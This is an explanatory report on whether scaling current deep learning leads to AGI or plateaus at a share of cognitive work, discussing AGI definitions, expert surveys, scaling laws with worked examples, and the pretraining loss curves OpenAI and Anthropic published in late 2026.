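# Whether scaling current deep learning leads to AGI or only to a large share of cognitive tasks

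## What "current approaches", "AGI" and "a share of cognitive tasks" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system whose intellectual abilities are as broad as a person's. Many of the largest AI companies now aim to build it within the next decade, mainly by scaling, which means building much the same kind of system with more data and computing power. Some people in the field expect scaling to lead to AGI, while others expect the gains to run out once machines can do a large share, perhaps half, of the thinking work that people do today.

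In early 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic said that AGI could come as early as 2026. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models, the type of system that ChatGPT and Claude run on) would not lead to human-level AI. The two men disagree about what machines will be able to do, but some of their apparent disagreement comes from their wording. "Just scaling up" describes a narrower program than the one Amodei has in mind, and "human-level" has several meanings.

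### How developers make a present system

Engineers start with a transformer, a neural network design that Google scientists introduced in 2017. They pretrain it by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of data. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Once the model is in use, its operator can use extra compute (calculations) on a hard question by having the model write out long reasoning or make many attempts. Compute used at this stage is called inference compute. Developers also connect the model to tools such as a browser or a programming environment to make an agent, a system that works through a job in steps.

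In the narrow sense, "current approaches" means training larger transformers on more data with more compute, while leaving the method otherwise unchanged. The wide sense also includes reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, tool use and steady improvements in training methods.

A person can consistently answer no to the narrow question and yes to the wide one. For example, an engineer might think that text prediction alone will never produce a model fit to be trusted with a week of programming, however large the model, because the internet is full of finished code but has few records of the false starts and repairs that led to it. She might also think that models will learn the missing skill by practicing on millions of programming tasks, with automatic tests to score each attempt, and that the same kind of training will work for other professions. Her answer to whether scaling leads to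 AGI would then depend on which question she thought she was being asked. LeCun's sentence, taken alone, commits him only to answering no to the narrow question. He also answers no to the wide one, for the further reason that he thinks models of this type lack an internal picture of how the world works.

The wide sense has no clear boundary. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* defines "current methods" similarly, as techniques that people already know, with no "qualitatively new ideas", but it is unclear how large an improvement must be to count as a new idea. In Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, Ben Turner treated reasoning models, which spend more compute on each query, as a sign that progress could continue even though scaling had stalled. Under the wide sense, those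 models are part of the approach whose limits are in dispute. Anyone who waits until an addition succeeds to decide whether it belongs to "current approaches" can conclude either that current approaches never fail or that they always do.

### Three definitions of AGI

Francesca Rossi, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), said in IBM's *Beyond big models* that "different people mean different things when they talk about AGI." Three of these meanings matter most here because the scaling question is different under each.

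OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the policy research organization RAND, adopts a similar standard and points out that it leaves open which tasks qualify and how much "most" is. If "most" means more than half, a system that stalls at 60% of the work would count as AGI, so the outcome sceptics predict would also be the one OpenAI set out to achieve.

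A stricter definition, which this report uses from here on, requires AGI to do essentially all the cognitive tasks people do, at the level of a capable professional, including learning new ones. Sarma and colleagues list a still more demanding definition, in which the machine must match the best human experts at virtually everything. Under either definition, a system that can do all but the last few percent of tasks is not AGI, even if those tasks all belong to one class of work, such as anything that requires months of accumulated knowledge about a particular client.

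The remaining definition concerns how well a system learns. Live Science described AGI as the point where machines learn as effectively as people or better, and the researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence is based on a similar idea. Under this definition, the share of work a system can do hardly matters. A model trained on every existing occupation would not qualify if it needed ten thousand examples to learn a new one, but a quick learner would qualify even if it knew no law or medicine. The relevant question about scaling is whether larger models need fewer examples.

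The choice of definition can settle the question before anyone measures anything. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argue that language models are already AGI. As Erika Johnson summarized their reasoning, no individual human masters every field or avoids all error, and few make revolutionary discoveries, so it is unfair to demand these of a machine. Current models hold adequate conversations, win gold medals at olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several subjects, which would be more than enough evidence of general intelligence in a person. This is a reasonable account of general intelligence in a single mind, but it does not establish whether any work will be left for people. Humans divide their labor, so a machine that replaced all of it would have to cover every specialty. Dan Hendrycks and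 colleagues, who score models against a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, put GPT-5 at 57%.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the median year for "full automation of labor" was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year difference partly to the time it takes to deploy a capability once it exists, and partly to framing. Framing probably explains much of it, because it is hard to see what labor would remain unautomated for seven decades after machines were better at every task. They also say that much disagreement remains when everyone uses the same definition and data.

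### What a share of the work is

"Half of cognitive work" sounds like a measurement. To make it one, somebody has to choose how much each task counts and how well the machine must do it. In symbols,

share = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where each w is the weight of a task, the weights add up to 1, and each a is 1 if AI can do that task to the chosen standard and 0 if it cannot.

The share of cognitive tasks that an AI can do depends on how the tasks are weighted and what standard the work must meet. Suppose a small accounting office has 40 hours of work a week: 20 hours entering invoices, 10 reconciling accounts, 6 writing letters to the tax authority, and 4 deciding how to treat disputed items. If AI can do everything but the disputed items as well as a competent junior, its share is 75% by number of tasks (three out of four) and 90% by hours (36 out of 40). If the disputed items bring in half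 of the fees, its share by fees is 50%. Under a stricter standard, which counts work only if no partner has to check it, the same AI might pass on invoice entry alone. Its share would then be 25% by number of tasks and 50% by hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a share of tasks and specifies nearly all the details. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. It may cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. Because the system must reach 90% in every such occupation, a very high share in software cannot make up for a low one in law.

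The share of work that AI can do also differs from the share it actually does. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in ordinary products and when it visibly affects the economy. Computer scientists tend to forecast the capability, while economists tend to forecast the effects. A prediction of AGI by 2030 is therefore compatible with a prediction of no major impact on labor until 2045.

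### Three kinds of plateau

A plateau is a level at which more scaling brings little or no improvement. Loss, ability and the share of work done can each plateau, and a plateau in one is weak evidence of a plateau in the others.

Loss measures how poorly a model predicts, on average, the next piece of text in material it has not seen. Pretraining aims to lower it. Ability is what the model can accomplish on tasks. The two are linked, but they don't always improve at the same rate. Suppose a calculation takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes correctly in about 11% of cases. At 90% per step it finishes correctly in 35%, and at 99% in 90%. Steady improvement in the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump in correct final answers, followed by a levelling off. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo,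 which found this kind of effect in published results. Apparent jumps in ability became smooth curves when the researchers scored probabilities instead of counting answers as right or wrong. Loss could also keep falling while ability stayed the same, if all that was left to learn were details of the text that no task depends on.

A model can go from good to superhuman at proving theorems and barely change the share of cognitive tasks that machines do, since few people prove theorems for a living. The share can also grow without new abilities. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe a "Cognitive Industrialization" in which machines take over more work because existing abilities become cheap, even if the best models stop gaining new ones. They assume that the compute cost of a fixed AI job falls by a factor of four each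 year. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. They acknowledge that this assumption may be too optimistic if most useful work turns out to need larger models that use more compute. Even so, the share of work that machines do could keep rising for years after abilities plateau. Genewein and colleagues add that the tasks still needing people would become bottlenecks in such an economy, which would increase the pressure to automate them too.

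### Where scaling could end

There are then three outcomes to tell apart:

- Scaling, in the narrow or the wide sense, reaches AGI.
- Ability levels off with some share of cognitive work within reach, and people keep the remainder indefinitely.
- Ability levels off until somebody finds a new idea, after which progress resumes.

The last two outcomes would look identical for some years. They differ in whether the missing idea exists and how hard it is to find, which no benchmark measures. Genewein and colleagues think progress might continue without major blockers until at least the end of the decade, but might equally run into the natural limits of the present paradigm by then.

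Sarma and colleagues call this question the "capability crux", where a crux is a question whose different answers lead to different forecasts. They ask whether existing deep learning architectures, including transformers, will suffice for AGI given more compute and data, or whether AGI needs fundamentally new approaches. Their report is the clearest account of the two positions, though it synthesizes other people's arguments and offers no new experiments. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked it.

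The camp they label "continuation and sufficiency" starts from scaling laws, the regular relationships between compute, data and loss. These have held over several orders of magnitude, and the camp sees no principled reason for them to fail at any particular size. It holds that synthetic data and better training can make up for a shortage of human-written text. It also takes the breadth of what large models can do as a sign that they are learning something general. Its members tend to expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s.

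The "plateau and insufficiency" camp is more mixed. Those with the shortest timelines expect targeted innovations to lead to AGI, such as combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, or LeCun's proposal to train systems on abstract representations of what they observe instead of on the next word. They mostly put AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. The most sceptical critics think that the systems have no grasp of cause and effect and that fluent language doesn't prove understanding. They expect AGI in the 2050s or later. Some hold the stronger view that present systems fall short of AGI and cannot invent the architecture that would reach it, so AGI depends on a human breakthrough.

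The two camps answer slightly different questions. Sarma and colleagues pose the question in the narrow sense, as a matter of more compute and data, but the people who answer yes also include tools, chains of reasoning and "incremental architectural improvements". The most moderate sceptics call for "improved architectures". An optimist who expects many small improvements and a moderate sceptic who expects two or three large ones may disagree about little except when AGI will arrive.

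Scaling laws are good evidence that loss will continue to fall, but much weaker evidence that a low enough loss amounts to general intelligence. The failures that sceptics cite, on problems unlike the training data and in long chains of reasoning, are real, but a failure in a 2024 model does not show whether the limit is permanent. Further progress on loss and familiar benchmarks would not settle the dispute, since both camps expect it. Sarma and colleagues instead propose testing whether the gains from training runs costing $10 billion or more carry over to tasks that are new to the model, require causal inference or take many steps. A suitable test would have to distinguish real generalization from very sophisticated interpolation between known examples, and they admit that designing one is an unsolved problem.

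### What researchers have said when asked

The most quoted evidence of expert opinion is a survey of 475 people that AAAI (2025) published with a report in March 2025. 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. About two thirds of respondents worked in academia and 53% came from North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

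The phrase "current AI approaches" leaves unclear whether reinforcement learning and long reasoning are included. Live Science reported the result as a verdict on large language models, which is narrower than the actual result. Other answers suggest what respondents thought was missing. The Decoder reported that more than 60% believed a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning built on explicit rules and logic rather than learned weights. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organize the report, told Live Science that current networks can represent many concepts only as something like an enormous lookup table with gaps.

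The 76% may be based on well under 475 people. AAAI let respondents choose which themes to answer questions on, and 31% chose embodied AI while 36% chose *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share chose AGI, the figure describes roughly 150 to 170 people. A sample of that size would still show a clear majority, but it would consist of people who had chosen the topic.

The survey's age matters more. Respondents answered before the results of 2026, so the 76% is not a reliable guide to what researchers think now. Live Science reported that some respondents pointed to flat benchmark scores and to the absence of GPT-5, which OpenAI released later in 2025. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues listed an AI-built proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language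 to another in under two weeks. Neither achievement shows that AI can do all cognitive work, and a respondent who had only the narrow sense in mind could reasonably stand by the original answer.

No later survey seems to have asked the same question. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed far more researchers (4,260) for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, but they did so in the summer of 2024 and asked mainly about risks and benefits. They also think surveys that treat researchers as forecasters hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion in the field.

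The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for forecasts between April 20 and May 11, 2026, using the strict definition quoted earlier. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the institute's panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate of a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The institute did not specify how AGI would be achieved, so its answers do not contradict AAAI's. A researcher can expect scaling to fail and still expect someone to find the missing idea by 2050.

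## How prediction improves with scale, and whether it has levelled off

Before paying for a training run, developers can forecast roughly how well the finished model will predict text. This predictability is a large part of the case for scaling. Between 2024 and late 2025, many people in the field came to believe that scaling had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Then, in November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published internal measurements in which prediction was improving faster than before.

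### Loss on a four-word sentence

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, shows how to turn those probabilities into a score, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model assigns a probability to "really" after reading "I", to "like" after "I really", and to "chocolate" after "I really like". The sentence's loss, which researchers also call cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these three probabilities.

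Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 2% after "I", "like" 20% after "I really", and "chocolate" 5% after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.91, 1.61 and 3.00, and the loss is their average, 2.84. A second model that gives "chocolate" 10% but is otherwise the same has a loss of 2.61. A model that gave the right word 100% every time would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is about 17 for the first model and 14 for the second. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.

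A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a coding scheme can use short codes for the words the model expects. A loss of 2.84 is about 4.1 bits per word, and a loss of 2.61 is about 3.8. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many other techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data.

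### The scaling law

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, working for OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls along smooth curves as the model, the data and the compute grow. Some of those curves held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted the formula that most people now mean by "the scaling law":

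L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss on text the model has not seen, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A/Nᵃ is the part of the loss due to the model's finite size, and B/Dᵇ is the part due to finite data. A and B set how large those parts are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. It is above zero because people who write "I really like" go on to write many different things, and no amount of training can determine which one a particular writer will choose.

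In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce DeepMind's fit. They recovered data from the plots in the DeepMind paper and found that the published constants matched this data poorly. They estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D calculations. With these constants, the best use of a fixed amount of compute is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. Model and data should grow together, so with ten times as much compute, each would be about 3.2 times as large.

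A model with 1 billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens has a size term of 0.357 and a data term of 0.356, so its predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530. The table shows the result of multiplying compute by ten, starting from this model and from one a hundred times larger.

| Weights | Training tokens | Compute (calculations) | Predicted loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.530 | 12.6 |
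| 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2.290 | 9.9 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.955 | 7.1 |
| 316 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.909 | 6.7 |

Ten times more compute lowers the small model's loss by 0.240 but the large model's by only 0.046. The large model's increase also takes ten thousand times as much compute, so each unit of improvement requires about fifty thousand times as much. Gains shrink because every tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor. Halving that gap takes nearly fifty times the compute. The scaling law therefore gives diminishing returns at every size, but it has no strict plateau where the gains stop.

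How a developer divides compute between model size and training data also matters. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Under the replication's constants, its limited data adds 0.132 to its loss, while its limited size adds 0.050. Hoffmann and colleagues used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the weights and nearly five times the data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

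The law describes a fixed method. A better network design or a better way to filter the data changes the constants and lowers the whole curve, so the law is evidence about "current approaches" only in the narrow sense. It also doesn't predict how quickly loss will fall over time. If a company keeps the same method and trains no larger models for three years, the law predicts no improvement in loss over those years.

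### Why pretraining seemed to have stalled

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Three months later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model for chat. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, wrote that each increase of 0.5 in the version number meant about ten times more pretraining compute. He found GPT-4.5 a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to pinpoint. It cost developers thirty times as much per input token as GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 scored 37% on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87%. By April 2025 OpenAI had decided to withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service.

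The disappointing step that led many people to conclude that scaling had hit a wall was roughly what the scaling law predicts at that size. In the worked example, going from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations lowers the loss by 0.031. Customers who pay thirty times the price for such a small change will be unhappy even if the law holds exactly.

OpenAI's measurements, which it kept private until November 2026, give the sceptics rather more support. They put GPT-4 at about 0.91 and GPT-4.5 at 0.876, a modest gain. The company then went back to weaker base models, which are models after pretraining but before reinforcement learning. o3, released two months after GPT-4.5, had a base model that scored 0.902. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, though it came almost three years later.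 He concludes that, apart from the larger size of GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining.

The people who saw a plateau in 2025 were right about the base models OpenAI was selling. Whether they were also right about pretraining depends on whether OpenAI had tried to train better ones and failed. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed frontier model since GPT-4o, in May 2024. If so, the plateau reflects trouble at one company more than a limit of pretraining, although such trouble could also be the first sign of a limit.

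### The loss curves of November and December 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had held out of training. It did this to support a proposal that AI companies agree to limits based partly on loss. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the rest come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

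| OpenAI model | Release | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Internal model | unreleased (November 2026) | 0.732 |

These numbers are lower than those in the worked example because code is more predictable than general web text, so the two sets are not comparable.

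METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out the unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that in this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity improved by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. The factor of seven is uncertain because the later line covers less than a year of releases. METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, as the Swedish outlet Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

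The choice of models matters even more than the choice of fit. GPT-4.5 had already reached 0.876 in early 2025, and GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, scored about the same, so part of the fall in 2026 only brought OpenAI back to where it had been. If we count only OpenAI's best base model to date, the pace hardly changed. Loss fell by 0.114 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, over somewhat more than two years, and by 0.115 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, over somewhat less than two. If we start from GPT-4 instead, the pace after GPT-4.5 was about four times the pace before it. These comparisons are crude and use only a handful of points, but they suggest that much of the bend comes from the flat middle of the series. The evidence that the plateau ended is much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate of acceleration.

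Anthropic replied on December 4 with its own curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the loss of Anthropic's models back to Claude 1. Kaplan left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic and is now its chief science officer. Anthropic uses different data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. 机器之心 lists the losses as 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for each of three successive Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November.

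Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year up to February 2025, 0.025 a year over the next fourteen months and 0.043 a year over the seven months after that. The last rate depends on counting the unreleased model. If we count only released models, the best is Fable 5.2, with a loss of 0.237, and most of the late acceleration disappears. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat.

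The Anthropic curve is weak evidence for a sudden acceleration but fairly strong evidence against a general plateau. At least one leading company was still getting substantial gains from pretraining during the year when a plateau in scaling was most widely discussed.

### What could have bent the curve

If the method stays fixed and compute grows steadily, the scaling law implies that loss falls more and more slowly. If loss falls faster than that, then compute grew unusually quickly, the method improved, or the measurement is misleading.

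Anthropic's evidence favours better methods. McCandlish, also now at Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that algorithms have improved so fast that total training compute has become a much poorer guide to a model's ability than its loss is. He adds that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, since companies need a lot of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

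Magic, a smaller company, has reported similar gains. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a training recipe that matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly half a million dollars. Magic has an interest in the claim and compared itself only with open-weight models, so we can't infer from the result what OpenAI did. But the result makes large efficiency gains easier to believe, and under the scaling law a tenfold gain in efficiency lowers the loss as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

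Larger training runs could also explain OpenAI's curve. If the company struggled with big runs for two years and then solved its problems, several years of planned growth might have arrived within months. OpenAI hasn't published the compute behind its models, and outsiders can't work it out from the loss figures alone because they don't know the floor for its code. Suppose, as in the worked example, that each tenfold increase in compute removes a third of the gap to the floor. If the floor is 0.5, the fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra needs about eight times more compute, which a large company could plausibly obtain in under two years. If the floor is 0.7, the same fall needs nearly four hundred times more, so better methods must account for much of it.

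Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has objected that OpenAI measured loss on code, while recent models are trained with more focus on code. A model that has seen more code will predict code better even if it has improved at nothing else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested whether the choice of text matters by measuring 19 open-weight reasoning models, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion weights, on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, all newer than the models' training data. Loss on the three sets of text correlated strongly, and his results barely depended on which one he used. This only partly answers Ord's objection, because when models differ in size by a factor of a hundred, the large ones will predict everything better than the small ones, and the correlation will be high whatever each developer put in the training data. A single company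 could still lower its loss on code by a few hundredths by training on a larger share of code.

Recent models may also have generated some of the held-out files, which would make those files easy to predict for later models trained on similar output. OpenAI could settle this by giving the dates and authorship of the files.

Ord also worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but possible, and OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small. Because every model was tested on the same files, an unlucky choice of files would distort the level of the whole curve more than the differences between models. A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could distort those differences more. OpenAI moved to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the series may not correct for the change. Suppose a model's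 total surprise over a file is 910. Spread over 1,000 tokens, that is a loss of 0.91. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, the loss becomes 0.96, although the model predicts the file exactly as well as before. An uncorrected change of this kind would make GPT-4o look worse than it was and hide progress between 2023 and 2024. It would not produce a fall in loss in 2026 unless OpenAI had since switched to a tokenizer that produces shorter tokens.

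Changes to the training recipe can also shift a model's loss. Kaplan notes that a developer can make the loss look worse without harming the finished product, for example by changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) declines at the end of training. He was concerned that companies might do this to evade a limit on loss, but recipe changes made for other reasons would distort a series of loss measurements in the same way.

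An artefact is unlikely to account for the whole fall, since Anthropic found a decline over the same period with other models and other data. Better methods probably explain much of Anthropic's progress. For OpenAI the division between methods, larger runs and code is unknown, and the data that would reveal it are easy to name:

- The compute used to train each model, which Raschka asks for. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve of loss against compute as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, larger runs explain the bend. If they lie well below it, methods do.
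- The loss of the same 13 models on recent web text, books and scientific papers. A bend that appears only on code would point to the training mixture.
- Loss per character instead of per token, on a larger test set, with margins of error.
- Small models trained with the 2023 recipe and the 2026 recipe on equal compute, which would isolate the gain from methods at little expense.

Further gains from scale require larger training runs, which are limited by money, chips, data and power. Gains from methods depend on people or machines continuing to find new ones, and the scaling law can't be used to predict whether they will. If most of the fall in 2026 came from methods, it supports the case for "current approaches" in the wide sense but adds little to the evidence from GPT-4.5 on the narrow question.

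### What a falling loss cannot show

The same fall in loss can reflect very different gains in ability, because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens have little bearing on whether a piece of work succeeds. Take a program of 1,000 tokens in which ten decide whether it runs, and suppose the average loss falls by 0.01, or 10 in total. The model may have improved by 0.01 on every token, in which case nobody will notice. Or it may have improved by 1 on each of the ten decisive tokens and not on the rest. If it used to give each of those ten a probability of 30%, it now gives each about 82%, and its chance of getting all ten right rises from about 1 in 170,000 to 13%.

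There is an argument that further improvement in prediction must eventually come from tokens that require understanding. A model learns spelling, grammar and stock phrases early because they are common and easy. After that, much of what remains predictable depends on understanding the subject, such as the next line of a proof or the repair that makes a program work. On this view, each further hundredth off the loss is harder to achieve because more of it depends on that understanding. But rare names, dates and file paths also remain, and a model can lower its loss by memorizing those. Nobody has published a breakdown of what the recent gains consist of.

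In several recorded cases, differences in loss did not match differences in ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but it scores 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Kaplan regards loss as "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", since reinforcement learning can add a great deal of capability (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

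Changes in OpenAI's loss and in benchmark scores have also come at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, in the middle of the period when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. In 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither ECI nor METR's own index has risen faster to match. In a note of December 5, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long output, for instance to reason at length. Progress in that skill could raise benchmark scores while the loss stays flat, and the balance between prediction and the use of long outputs has varied over the years in OpenAI's models. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

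Ivanov estimated how much of models' progress is not reflected in their loss. Among his 19 models, the ECI score at a given loss rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the open-weight frontier improved overall. By that estimate, better prediction accounts for roughly the other half of the frontier's progress. He warns that the proportion may not hold for the leading companies' closed models.

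The scaling law predicts a model's loss, but not which capabilities the model will have at that loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked when OpenAI's graph appeared that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which point on it. Pachocki has now made such a prediction. He associates the first groundbreaking results in mathematics with a loss of about 0.76, and he expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. At the pace METR measured for 2026, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in under three months, so his forecast could be tested early in 2027 if he first specifies which capabilities count.

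## What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add

Pachocki's forecast extends a list of abilities that OpenAI's models had already shown as their loss fell. 杨 (2026) gives the earlier entries in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. At a loss of about 0.99, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. At about 0.91, GPT-4 could reason effectively by writing out intermediate steps, which led to OpenAI's later reasoning models. The models gained powerful abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics once their loss fell below 0.8, before the mathematical breakthroughs at about 0.76.

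Pachocki takes the list as support for his view that other techniques mostly harness what pretraining creates. Raschka similarly holds that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it. But the list can't establish this view, because OpenAI also applied more reinforcement learning over the same years. According to 杨, Pachocki concedes that long written reasoning can greatly improve a model's results without lowering its loss.

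Pretraining alone does raise test scores in a predictable way. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple law when the ratio of training tokens to weights stays fixed:

−ln(accuracy) = K/Cᵃ

C is the compute spent on training, and K and a are constants for each benchmark. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts the left side by a third, a model that scores 50% would score 63% with ten times the compute and 73% with a hundred times. Such forecasts work for existing benchmarks on which smaller models have a measurable score. Pachocki's forecast is about abilities that nobody has written a test for yet, so the law is little help with it.

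### Equal loss, unequal ability

Epoch AI calculates its Capabilities Index (ECI) on the assumption that a model's expected score on a test depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the test, and s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5, released fourteen months later, has 150.

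In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan used Anthropic's version of this index to show how much a model's loss fails to measure. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Loss of its base model | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The effect is smaller among Anthropic's models, where three successive Sonnet models with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5, which had a much better base model than GPT-4o but was not trained as a reasoning model, scored ten points higher than GPT-4o.

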